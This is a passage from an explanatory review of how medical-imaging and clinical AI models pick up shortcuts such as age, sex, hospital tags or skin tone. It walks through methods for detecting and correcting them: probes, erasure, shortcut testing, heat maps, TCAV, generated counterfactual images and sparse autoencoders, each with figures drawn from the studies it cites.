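To see whether race could be responsible, they plotted the directions along which the representations varied most. The main direction separated ill from healthy patients. Younger patients clustered towards "no finding", but there was no obvious pattern by race or sex. They then trained another network to predict race and sex as well as disease. In its representation, sex dominated the first direction, disease the second, and race the third and fourth. It detected disease about as well as the first network. This resembles the weights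 (1, 0), because race is encoded but along different directions from disease.

The evidence is suggestive at best. Weak relationships may not be visible in plots, and statistical tests did show that the effusion scores of Black patients were distributed differently. The result may also not hold for other models. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* describes the same kind of inspection of a foundation model, whose representations differed more by sex and race than those of a model trained on CheXpert.

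### Varying how strongly a model encodes age

Brown and colleagues varied how strongly a disease model encodes age. Their method, shortcut testing, gives the model a second output that predicts the patient's age from the same representation. During training, they multiply the age output's influence on the shared layers by a chosen factor. A positive factor strengthens the encoding of age, and a negative one weakens it. They trained an effusion model with 25 factors and five random starts for each, producing 125 versions.

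They measured age encoding by how many years a probe's age estimates were off. Guessing the average age for everyone gave an error of 13.6 years, a network trained only to predict age had an error of 6.4 years, and the probe on the ordinary effusion model had an error of 11.9 years. They measured unfairness by how steeply the model's error rates changed with age. If age encoding causes unfairness, versions of the model with a larger age error should be fairer, so age error and unfairness should be negatively correlated.

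To check the method, they also ran it on training data in which they had strengthened or removed the link between age and effusion.

| Training data | Age difference, ill minus healthy | Correlation of age error with unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
| Link strengthened | 11.2 years | −0.67 |
| Link removed | About zero | 0.12 (not significant) |

The test responded as expected and found a weak shortcut in the original data. The same experiment shows that a probe alone reveals little about whether a model uses age. Among model versions from which a probe predicted age with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age when the training data were balanced and by 47% per decade when the link with age was strengthened.

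For enlarged hearts, versions of the model that encoded race more strongly were less fair. Some versions were fairer than the original model and just as accurate, so a developer could use one of those instead.

Age can also be a legitimate cue, since many diseases become more common with age. Brown and colleagues therefore define a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that changes fairness without considerably improving performance. The user must decide what counts as considerable. The method also requires training many versions of a model, and it can detect a shortcut but not measure its size.

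### Shortcut or shared biology

Erasure takes less computation because the foundation model stays frozen and only the final classifier needs retraining. In the erasure experiments described earlier, Kim and colleagues compared how far the AUROC fell across 1,440 combinations of characteristic, finding and model. The strength of the association between characteristic and finding in the data explained about half of the variation, and the choice of foundation model made no detectable difference.

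This result is expected if classifiers exploit whatever correlations the data offer. The two-axis example predicts the same result for a model that does not, because erasing a characteristic that is correlated with the disease also erases some of the disease signal. Removing heart failure did the most damage, and heart failure changes the heart and lungs in ways that a radiologist would want the model to detect.

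The problem is hardest for age, because glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve, becomes much more common with age, and both alter the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. If erasing age makes a glaucoma model worse, the model may have been treating older-looking eyes as diseased, or the signs of glaucoma may partly coincide with the signs of age. In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) calls the first explanation a shortcut and the second an overlap, and proposes a test to separate them.

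The test pairs each patient who has the disease with a healthy patient of the same sex whose age is within two years. Age and sex then carry almost no information about the diagnosis, so a shortcut based on them should stop helping, while an overlap in the image should remain. Sharma retrains the classifier on the pairs, erases age and sex, and measures the change in AUROC. Removing any two directions can do some damage, so Sharma repeats the erasure with ages and sexes shuffled among the patients and subtracts the average result:

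excess = change in AUROC on the matched pairs − average change after shuffling

A clearly negative excess indicates an overlap. Because one set of pairs might be unusual, Sharma averages the excess over 20 random pairings.

Sharma applied the test to six foundation models. Three processed retinal photographs from two collections, PAPILA (420 eyes) and ODIR-5K (6,713 images, 316 of them labelled for glaucoma). The other three processed chest X-rays from the NIH collection. Erasing age and sex lowered the AUROC in all 12 combinations of model and task. The table gives the range of changes in AUROC across the three models for each task, with decreases shown as positive numbers.

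| Task | Loss, all patients | Excess loss, matched on age | Excess loss, matched on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | 0.032–0.090 | None | Not tested |
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | 0.008–0.022 | Up to 0.008 | 0.001 or less |
| Enlarged heart | Up to 0.026 | 0.002–0.008 | 0.001 or less |
| Pleural effusion | 0.013–0.022 | Under 0.001 | Under 0.001 |

In PAPILA, the loss disappeared once Sharma matched the patients on age, although the classifiers could still detect glaucoma in the matched eyes with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.80. PAPILA had only 79 matched pairs, too few to match on sex as well. For ODIR-5K and enlarged hearts, matching on age alone left a small loss that looked like shared biology. That loss disappeared when Sharma also matched on sex, so it seems to have come from a shortcut through sex. Sharma concludes that a shortcut is the best explanation in every case.

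That conclusion is better supported for the chest X-rays than for the eye images. Sharma checked the test by planting an artificial overlap, moving the representations of diseased patients along the age direction by a quarter of a standard deviation. Sharma puts the smallest reliable excess loss at 0.005, because a planted pure shortcut sometimes produced false readings of up to that size. The planted overlap produced an easily detected excess of 0.010 for enlarged hearts, but only 0.004 for glaucoma in ODIR-5K, although the loss on all patients rose from 0.022 to 0.081. The classifier had rebuilt most of the erased signal from other, correlated directions. The test could therefore miss a moderate overlap between glaucoma and ageing.

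Sharma also uses the word "shortcut" broadly, for any use of age that stops helping once age no longer predicts the diagnosis. This includes sensibly taking into account that older people get glaucoma more often. In PAPILA, the healthy volunteers were younger than the patients, so the link between age and glaucoma partly reflects recruitment. Relying on this exaggerated link would be unjustified in a clinic where healthy and ill patients are of similar ages. If the link in the training data matched the one in the clinic, using it would improve the average prediction but cause more false alarms in healthy older people.

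Researchers can look for those false alarms without access to a model's representation. Among healthy eyes in PAPILA, the glaucoma score of one model, RETFound, had a correlation of 0.26 with age. The people with the ten highest-scoring healthy eyes were on average 15 years older than those with the ten lowest-scoring. An ophthalmologist who did not know the ages or scores detected no difference between the two groups in the size of the cup, the hollow in the optic disc that widens in glaucoma.

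After Sharma fine-tuned RETFound on PAPILA, its AUROC barely changed (0.83 before, 0.83–0.84 after), but the correlation with age rose to between 0.47 and 0.50. On the larger ODIR-5K collection, fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.91 and the correlation only from 0.11 to about 0.15. The collections differ in both size and age structure, so it is unclear which of these explains the different results.

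Erasure can also be less complete than it appears. After Sharma applied a method that provably prevents any linear classifier from recovering age, a small neural network could still predict whether patients in ODIR-5K were over 60 with an AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.722 before erasure. In the chest X-ray experiments of Kim and colleagues, the AUROC for recovering sex in this way was 0.97. A nonlinear classifier that uses an "erased" representation may therefore still have access to the patient's age and sex.

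### Fairness corrections at new hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR and tested whether correcting them for one hospital's patients also makes them fair elsewhere. Models that encoded a characteristic more strongly tended to have larger gaps between groups, with a correlation of 0.82 for age and "no finding". Kim and colleagues found that strongly encoded characteristics often mattered little, but they compared different characteristics within the same frozen models, so the two results are compatible. A correlation across models is weaker evidence than an intervention, because the settings that change the encoding may also change other things.

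At the original hospital, an ordinary model's miss rate for enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Some correction methods closed this gap with little loss of AUROC. One gives more weight in training to whichever group the model performs worst on. Another trains a second network to predict a characteristic such as age from the disease model's representation, and trains the disease model to prevent this.

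Yang and colleagues then tested the models on five other collections. The most accurate models in Boston were usually the most accurate elsewhere, but fairness did not carry over as well. In five of 16 combinations of task and characteristic, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was only weakly positive. The researchers also took a model from Stanford that was equally likely to miss disease in men and women and applied it to the Boston data. Its miss rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and by 0.8 for men. A correction that uses data from only one hospital cannot account for that kind of change.

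A developer who has no data from the new hospital still has to choose a version of the model. Across 42 combinations of collection, task and characteristic, the version that encoded the characteristic least was fairer on average at new hospitals than the version with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Probes can therefore help developers choose between models, even though they cannot show what a particular model uses. In the "no finding" models, however, those with a smaller gap in error rates between age groups tended to have a larger difference in calibration between them (a correlation of −0.85). Where a characteristic affects the disease, as sex does in breast cancer, Yang and colleagues do not recommend removing all reliance on it.

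### Information that remains after a correction

Two models corrected for a shortcut can be equally accurate and still differ in what they encode. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) compared methods that split the representation in two, with one half for the disease and the other for the suspected shortcut. During training, a penalty discourages statistical dependence between the halves. Müller and Berens also tested rebalancing, which shows the model rare combinations of disease and shortcut more often.

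In one experiment, Müller and Berens trained models to detect pleural effusion on CheXpert images, 95% of which showed either a man with an effusion or a woman without one. They then tested the models on images in which the link between sex and effusion was reversed. They also checked whether a patient's 30 nearest neighbours in the disease half of the representation predicted the patient's sex better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time.

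| Method | AUROC, original test set | AUROC, link reversed | Sex identified from the disease half |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Adversarial training (no split) | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Rebalancing with a distance-correlation penalty | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual-information penalty | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

The uncorrected model did slightly worse than guessing once the link was reversed, so it had relied heavily on sex. The last three methods have nearly the same AUROC. But after rebalancing alone, the disease half still encoded sex. The model had apparently learned to give that information little weight, as in the two-axis example with weights (1, 0).

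The leftover information may be harmless if nobody changes the model. But if a developer reuses the representation and trains a new final layer on data in which sex again predicts disease, that layer could learn the shortcut. In a second experiment, which used retinal scans with an artificial noise pattern as the shortcut, the leftover information was accompanied by lower accuracy. After rebalancing, the pattern was still identifiable in 80% of cases, and the AUROC with the link reversed was 0.90. Adding the distance-correlation penalty reduced identifiability to 55% and raised the AUROC to 0.98.

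Links as strong as 95% are rare in real data, and a real dataset usually contains several links. *MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) extends the mutual-information approach to handle more than one. The researchers trained models to tell younger from older people in brain scans in which both sex and the study that supplied the scan predicted age. When they reversed both links, an uncorrected model's accuracy fell from 96% to 27%, while their method's fell from 84% to 83%. Rebalancing reached 82% with the links reversed, but it more than tripled the number of training samples. MIMM-X has so far handled up to three factors like sex and source study, and researchers have to name each one before training.

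## Heat maps, concept scores and generated images as tests for unknown shortcuts

Every test in the previous section began with a possible shortcut that somebody had named, such as age, sex or the hospital. G-AUDIT can identify possible shortcuts, but only among the attributes a dataset records. Heat maps, concept scores and generated images start from the trained model instead, and developers often use them hoping to find a shortcut that nobody had thought of.

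### From a gradient to a heat map

An image model computes a score S for each class. The gradient of that score has one entry for each pixel, which is the rate at which the score changes as the pixel gets brighter. The simplest heat map shows the size of each entry:

heat at pixel i = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

If a model's score were 3 × (brightness of a hospital tag) + 1 × (brightness of the lung edge), the heat map would show 3 at the tag and 1 at the lung edge, so the tag would stand out.

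Real networks are more complex, and the gradient can miss a decisive cue. Suppose the tag's brightness t runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the score S rises with t only until halfway, so that S = min(1, 2t). A white tag raises the score from 0 to 1, but making it slightly darker changes nothing, so the gradient is zero and the heat map is blank at the tag. A method called integrated gradients avoids this by fading the image in from black, averaging each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplying that average by the pixel's total change in brightness. In the example, this gives 1, the tag's whole contribution.

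Other methods alter the gradient differently. SmoothGrad averages it over many noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals while working back through the network. Grad-CAM goes back only as far as the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarser map.

Heat maps can reveal differences between models with the same AUROC. In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019), Young, Booth and colleagues trained 30 networks to tell melanoma from ordinary moles, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Three networks with the same AUROC produced noticeably different heat maps. One network classified a melanoma correctly with 99.9% confidence, while another misclassified it with 99.6% confidence. The second network's heat map highlighted the dark corners of the photograph, which have nothing to do with the lesion.

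Most of the maps were less informative, and some covered almost the entire lesion. Young and colleagues also warn that some heat-map methods mostly trace edges, regardless of what the network has learned. Dermatologists look at the border of a lesion when they diagnose melanoma, so a map of edges can look medically sensible by accident. Young and colleagues suggest treating heat on an irrelevant part of the image as a reason to disregard a prediction, but not heat on the lesion as a reason to trust it.

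### Scoring a concept

A heat map shows where a cue is but not what it is. In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which measures a model's response to a concept the user chooses, such as a hospital tag.

The user collects images with and without the concept and trains a linear probe to separate them. The probe's weights give a concept direction, v. For each image of a class, the user then calculates how the class score would respond to a small step in that direction:

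sensitivity = (∂S/∂z₁)v₁ + (∂S/∂z₂)v₂ + … + (∂S/∂z_d)v_d

TCAV score = images of the class with a sensitivity above 0 / all images of the class

As before, z₁ to z_d are the numbers in the latent representation. A direction can get a high score by chance, so users repeat the procedure many times and test whether the result is statistically significant.

Unlike a probe, TCAV distinguishes the two versions of the two-axis model from the previous section. The model's score was w₁ × disease + w₂ × hospital, so its gradient is (w₁, w₂) and its sensitivity along the hospital direction (0, 1) is w₂. The version that ignores the hospital has a sensitivity of 0 and a TCAV score of 0, while the version that uses it has a sensitivity of 0.5 and a TCAV score of 1.

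The result depends on computing the direction correctly. When hospital A had more ill patients than hospital B, the difference between the hospitals' averages was (0.6, 1). Along that direction, even the model that ignores the hospital has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a TCAV score of 1, which is a false alarm. Delzer and Bender recommend computing the direction from images of a single class. In the example, comparing only the ill patients at each hospital gives (0, 1) again. The score also uses only the sign of the sensitivity, so a negligible response counts as much as a large one.

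### Planting a hospital tag, stripes and a blur

To test whether such methods reveal a shortcut, researchers need models known to have one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, made such models by altering the training images. They used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of bone age, knee X-rays graded for osteoarthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They gave the images of one class a hospital tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, that class was children who had not reached puberty.

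They confirmed that a model had learned the shortcut by adding the signal to images that lacked it:

spurious score = images that switch to the marked class when the signal is added / images without the signal that the model had put in another class

A model counted as relying on the shortcut if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores were below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

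To evaluate heat maps, they used a measure of visual similarity on which two random images score close to 0. They read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They made three comparisons:

- **Known signal:** the shortcut model's map of an image with the signal, against an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high value is good.
- **Unknown signal:** the shortcut model's map of an image without the signal, against a normal model's map of the same image. A high value is bad, because a user looking at ordinary images would notice nothing wrong.
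- **False alarm:** the two models' maps of an image with the signal. A high value is bad, because the normal model then appears to rely on the signal too.

The table gives the results for the hand X-rays.

| Method | Tag, known | Tag, unknown | Tag, false alarm | Blur, known | Blur, unknown | Blur, false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
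| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

All four methods marked the tag fairly well when the image contained it, and none of them marked the blur. The pattern was similar for the other images. For knees, the values were 0.47 to 0.76 with a known tag and 0.13 to 0.31 with a known blur. For dogs, they were 0.71 to 0.88 and 0.29 to 0.35. The exact blur values may be unreliable, because an appendix table gives much higher ones (0.49 to 0.92) for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays.

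Guided backpropagation highlighted the tag best, but its maps hardly differed between the shortcut model and the normal one. Earlier research had found that maps from methods of this type barely depend on what the later layers of a network have learned.

False alarms were common. Adebayo and colleagues compared the normal models' maps with the ideal map, which marks only the tag. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient map scored 0.76 for the normal model, which ignored the tag, and 0.71 for the model that relied on it.

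The figures for the unknown tag are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heat maps fail to reveal an unknown signal, but by their own scale, three of the four methods produced maps that were only weakly similar between the two models. However, a hospital user has no normal model for comparison, and Young and colleagues found that heat maps also vary between equally accurate models, so an unfamiliar-looking map is poor evidence of a shortcut.

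TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested those concepts, but it had trouble detecting reliance on the blur even when they tested for it. To simulate a user who does not suspect a shortcut, they tested only concepts that a radiologist would use to judge bone age, such as the wrist and the finger joints. The scores for these concepts did not differ significantly between shortcut and normal models. TCAV did raise fewer false alarms than the heat maps.

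They tested a third approach, influence functions, which rank each training image by how much the model's error on a given test image would change if that training image were removed from the training data. When the test image had a tag and the model relied on tags, more of the top-ranked training images had tags. The user still had to choose a test image with a tag and notice what the top-ranked training images had in common.

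One possible solution is to let a program propose the concepts by cutting images into segments. When Adebayo and colleagues tried this, the program isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they examined, and it did not work for the stripes and the blur.

### Two hundred people and a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues also tested what people conclude from heat maps, which similarity scores do not measure. They recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, and asked how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only a randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

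| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had received a warning and saw TCAV scores rejected the shortcut model. Without a warning, explanations lowered that model's median rating from 4 only to 3, the middle of the scale. Showing influential training images lowered the normal model's rating just as much. The participants were not clinicians judging a medical system. A later section covers how clinicians respond to explanations.

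Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these methods can confirm that a model relies on a visible shortcut that the user already suspects. They found the methods ineffective for detecting unknown shortcuts, especially ones that are hard to see, such as the blur. They advise testing a suspected shortcut by computing the heat map for an image that contains the signal, and for the class that the signal is thought to predict.

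The experiments covered four heat-map methods, as well as TCAV and influence functions, on a small six-layer network and the standard 50-layer network ResNet-50. The results may not apply to Grad-CAM or large foundation models, which were not tested. The planted signals were much more consistent than most real ones.

### Heat maps for a whole dataset

Inspecting thousands of heat maps one by one is impractical, and a shortcut may affect only some of them. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) groups similar heat maps automatically, so a person can review the groups without having to specify a suspected shortcut in advance. Delzer and Bender illustrate it with handwritten digits, where half of the zeros were red and all other digits were white. The heat maps for the zeros formed two clusters. In one, the network had recognised the digit by its colour, and in the other by its shape.

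A 2026 reproducibility study found that SpRAy struggled when the features were more complex or when very few images contradicted the shortcut. This is a serious weakness for medical use, where both conditions are common. The study mainly compares ways of correcting shortcuts and does not repeat the experiments of Adebayo and colleagues.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method for locating cues that people cannot see. OSCAR compares the model under test with a model that predicts the suspected attribute, such as sex, and a model that predicts the disease but was trained on data in which the attribute and the disease are nearly unrelated.

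OSCAR divides all the heat maps into the same regions, ranks the regions in each map by average heat, and takes each region's median rank across the test images to produce one ranking per model. It then correlates the tested model's ranking with the sex model's, after removing from both whatever the balanced model's ranking can predict. A high correlation means that the two models' heat maps highlight similar regions, beyond what the disease itself would explain.

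In one experiment, 99.5% of the 10,000 training X-rays showed either a woman with a pleural effusion or a man without one. The correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for ResNet-50 and 0.76 to 0.80 for another network, and it fell towards zero as the researchers balanced the data. A probe was much less informative because it recovered sex from ResNet-50 almost equally well after training on the skewed data (AUROC 0.924) and on balanced data (0.909).

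The regions behind the correlation were spread across the X-ray, perhaps because breast tissue casts a shadow over much of the chest. This spread made the shortcut hard to correct. When Achara and colleagues reduced the influence of these regions, worst-group accuracy rose from 26% to 30% for ResNet-50 and fell from 35% to 33% for the other network. The same correction raised ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 21% to 75% on photographs of faces, where it had used gender to predict hair colour.

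OSCAR can detect a shortcut that people cannot see, but only if someone already suspects it, because the method needs a label for the attribute. It also requires aligned images. It compares only locations, so it cannot tell whether two models that rely on the same region use the same information from it. Achara and colleagues describe the result as correlational evidence.

### Images generated to change the prediction

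A counterfactual image shows how a picture would have to differ for the model to predict something else. Researchers train a generative model to make changes that look realistic. If they adjusted the pixels directly until the prediction flipped, the changes could look like faint random noise and reveal nothing about the features the model uses.

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues trained their generator to meet three goals. A second network, trained to distinguish real images from generated ones, should classify the new image as real. The classifier under study should give the new image a chosen score. The generator should also be able to turn the new image back into the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

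In an earlier version of the method, the second network compared each generated image with real images that the classifier had scored similarly. This encouraged the generator to add anything those images had in common, including features that did not affect the classifier's score. DeGrave and colleagues removed that comparison so that the generator would alter a feature only if doing so changed the score.

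The researchers generated two versions of each picture, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Doctors then compared the two versions with each other rather than with the original. If the generator alters every picture in some systematic way, both versions should contain that alteration.

### What dermatologists found in five skin classifiers

The team, which included the three researchers who had examined Covid-19 detectors, applied this method to five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless look-alikes. Two were smartphone apps, two came from academic research, and one was modeled on the winner of a public competition. The journal version of the study is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023).

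Two dermatologists compared hundreds of image pairs for each classifier, without knowing which classifier a pair came from or which version the classifier had labeled malignant. They first described the differences in their own words. The researchers then turned those descriptions into a list of terms for the remaining pairs, but the dermatologists could still add new ones.

The most common difference was how dark the lesion was, which varied in most pairs. Like dermatologists, nearly all the classifiers treated darker lesions as more likely to be malignant. The exception was ModelDerm, an academic classifier, which treated darker lesions as more benign in images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. Its developers had not trained it on such images. Some classifiers also responded to irregular pigment networks, the number of colours or a blue-white veil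 over the lesion, all recognised signs of melanoma.

Hair, brown spots, skin texture and a pink tint in the surrounding skin also affected predictions, and the direction of the effect could vary between classifiers. For example, brown spots made some classifiers more likely to predict malignancy and others less likely. In one case, the smartphone app Scanoma classified a harmless lesion as melanoma partly because the skin around it lacked prominent grooves.

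In ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin was consistently associated with a malignant prediction. This was most prominent in the competition-style classifier, whose training images showed only light skin. The classifiers might therefore raise more false alarms in people with dark skin. But the generator may not separate skin tone from lighting, so the images cannot show whether the classifiers responded to skin tone or lighting.

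DeGrave and colleagues tested one of these findings directly by shifting the colours of 20,260 real images and recording how each classifier's output changed. A pinker tint made DeepDerm, the other academic classifier, predict melanoma less often and Scanoma predict it more often, as the generated images had suggested. This is stronger evidence than the dermatologists' descriptions because only the colour changed. The researchers had no reliable way to change most other attributes, such as the presence of a pigment network, without altering anything else.

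### Eyeliner, exposure and a ring around the cornea

The dermatologists saw images in which several features could change at once. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) used a generator called StylEx to change one feature at a time. They trained StylEx alongside an already trained classifier, so that StylEx's internal settings captured the visual features that affect the classifier's predictions. They raised and lowered each setting in many images and kept the settings that most often shifted the prediction by more than 0.15. A panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists looked at the altered images and proposed explanations.

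The study covered eight prediction tasks that used photographs of the retina, photographs of the outside of the eye, or chest X-rays. The method recovered several known signs, which suggests that it works. For example, adding spoke-like opacities to the lens raised the predicted probability of a cataract, and enlarging the heart raised the predicted probability that an X-ray was abnormal.

It also found some features with no direct connection to the condition. Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin. Adding eyeliner also raised the predicted probability that the person was female, and low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age. The panel concluded that the classifier had probably picked up a confounder, which developers would need to address before anyone used the model.

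The exposure of a chest X-ray affected whether the classifier called it abnormal. The panel suspected that the cause was portable X-rays, which are taken of sicker patients and vary more in exposure. The paper's results section links abnormality with overexposure, but its abstract links it with underexposure.

A third case involved a pale ring around the cornea that becomes more common with age. A thicker ring lowered the predicted probability of poorly controlled blood sugar, although blood sugar tends to rise with age. The photographs came from a diabetic eye screening programme, which refers its sickest patients elsewhere. The panel therefore suggested that the older patients who remained were unusually healthy. If so, the classifier had learned a pattern that the referral rules created and that would not hold in a clinic that keeps its sickest patients.

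These explanations are plausible, but the panel proposed them after seeing the results. For example, in the classifier that predicted race from chest X-rays, raising the collarbones in the image lowered the predicted probability that the patient was Black. The panel had expected the opposite, because high collarbones suggest a portable X-ray and it had expected portable X-rays to be more common among Black patients. It then pointed out that White patients made up a larger share of the portable images in this training set. This explanation may be correct, but the panel could have found an explanation for either result.

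### Does naming a change prove a shortcut?

If experts agree that the malignant version of a picture has less hair, that does not show that hair alone changed the prediction, because the generator may also have changed something else. Even if hair did change the prediction, the experts would still have to decide whether the amount of hair is evidence of malignancy.

Roxana Daneshjou, a member of the team that audited the skin classifiers, told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that a classifier had made "an incorrect association between melanoma likelihood and hairiness". The team was more cautious in its paper, noting that hair may indicate where on the body a lesion is, and that brown spots may indicate age or past exposure to the sun, which is a risk factor for melanoma. Neither cue is in the established guidelines for diagnosing melanoma, but each could carry some real information.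 Determining whether the classifier should rely on a cue would require data on whether it still predicts melanoma among the patients who will use the classifier.

How often experts name a change is also a poor measure of its importance. DeGrave and colleagues point out that the count depends on how many images the feature applies to, what the generator tends to alter and what people notice. Experts could miss a subtle change that has a large effect on the prediction. Lang and colleagues found some changes that the experts could see but not describe or explain. An audit that finds nothing suspicious therefore cannot rule out a shortcut, especially one as faint as a scanner's noise pattern.

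*Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes a newer method that generates retinal images with a diffusion model, which builds a picture by gradually removing noise. Experts judged the images realistic. Realistic images make the experts' task easier, but they do not show whether a cue is evidence of disease.

A more direct approach is to ask the expert whether the diagnosis has changed. If a generated image still shows a harmless mole but the classifier now labels it melanoma, the classifier is wrong about that image, and whatever changed is a candidate shortcut. Delzer and Bender tested a correction method based on this idea, counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds such images to the training data with their original labels. Of the methods they compared, it improved performance on new data most consistently.

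The method depends on a teacher who can tell whether the diagnosis has changed. In experiments, the teacher can be a second model without the shortcut, but in practice it would be a doctor. This is a limitation for melanoma, because doctors normally confirm the diagnosis with a biopsy, which they can't perform on a generated lesion.

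## Sparse autoencoders on medical images, heart tracings and health records

The dermatologists who compared generated pictures could report only the changes they noticed. A sparse autoencoder instead starts from the model's latent representations. It is a small network that rewrites each one as a few active features from a large dictionary, which it learns without labels. People or language models then name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

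### How the dictionary forms

Researchers run many patients' data through a trained model, whose parameters stay fixed, and collect the representation h of each input at one layer. They then train the sparse autoencoder to compress and rebuild these representations:

z = TopK(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The encoder (W_enc and b_enc) computes one number, an activation, for every feature in the dictionary. TopK keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction in the latent space. The decoder multiplies each remaining activation by its feature's direction, then adds the results and a constant together. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimize the average squared distance between the original and rebuilt representations.

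The limit on active features makes the dictionary useful. Suppose a representation has two numbers, k is 1, and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). For an X-ray represented as (1.2, 1.6), an encoder that uses the same directions computes activations of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. TopK keeps the third, and 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) reproduces the representation exactly. Without the third feature, the closest result would be (0, 1.6), with a squared error of 1.44. If many X-rays lie along the third direction, training lowers the error by giving them their own feature. Researchers who look at the X-rays with the highest activations for that feature might then find that they all show a chest drain.

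A sparse autoencoder can find a cue such as the drain without anyone suspecting it beforehand. A probe or a TCAV score needs examples with and without the cue, but the reconstruction error above uses no labels for cues. The autoencoder can learn a feature for a scanner as easily as for a tumour, if the scanner affects the representations enough for its feature to be among the k used. Someone still has to recognise that a named feature is misleading, as doctors did with the asthma term in the pneumonia model.

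### What ten features recover from CT and MRI scans

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, applied sparse autoencoders to two foundation models' representations of 909,873 image slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans. BiomedParse is specialised for medical images, and DINOv3 is a general image model. The reconstructions captured up to 94.1% of the variation in BiomedParse's representations (an R² of 0.941) and up to 84.1% in DINOv3's.

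They also tested how well a few features could replace the whole representation in classifying anatomy. Ten features recovered 87.8% of BiomedParse's performance and 82.4% of DINOv3's. These percentages overstate the result because they are shares of the AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing. BiomedParse's full representation scored 0.907, so ten features scored about 0.80, and guessing would count as recovering 55%.

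A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a model's activations accurately without learning meaningful features. As a control, the researchers trained the same kind of autoencoder on a copy of BiomedParse with random parameters. Its reconstructions reached an R² of 0.915, but its features classified anatomy with an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.65.

To name the features, a language model that can read images wrote a description of each one based on some of the slices that activated it most and information about the scan. A separate run of the same model then picked the right description from five options for 83 of 100 DINOv3 features and 70 of 100 BiomedParse features, compared with 20 expected from guessing. But the test used the 100 features from each model that scored best for consistency, and the wrong options described other features, so even a rough description could be picked correctly.

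The named features covered the type of scan, the imaging plane, the anatomy and the patient's demographics. The method can therefore reveal the kind of information a model could use as a shortcut. But the dataset excluded diseased patients, so the study could not test whether any of these features influences a diagnosis.

### A near-perfect prediction of death

A model of health records allows a harder test, because its features can be compared on a clinical outcome. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, studied FlatASCEND. This model reads a patient's record as a sequence of events, such as a high troponin result or a prescription for metformin, and predicts the next event and when it will happen. It represents each event with 384 numbers, which the sparse autoencoder rewrote as 16 active features from a dictionary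 of 3,072.

The researchers trained a separate dictionary at each of ten points in the model. In outpatient records, 46% of the features at the input responded to only one kind of event. By layer 6, fewer than 1% did, and the average feature responded to 30 kinds.

Some of the layer-6 features look like clinical concepts. One was active mainly for high troponin, a sign of heart damage, and also for a high white blood cell count and electrolyte replacement. It predicted death better than any other single feature. Another was active for benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, which are used to sedate patients on ventilators. This feature is as easy to interpret as the troponin feature, but it reflects what staff did.

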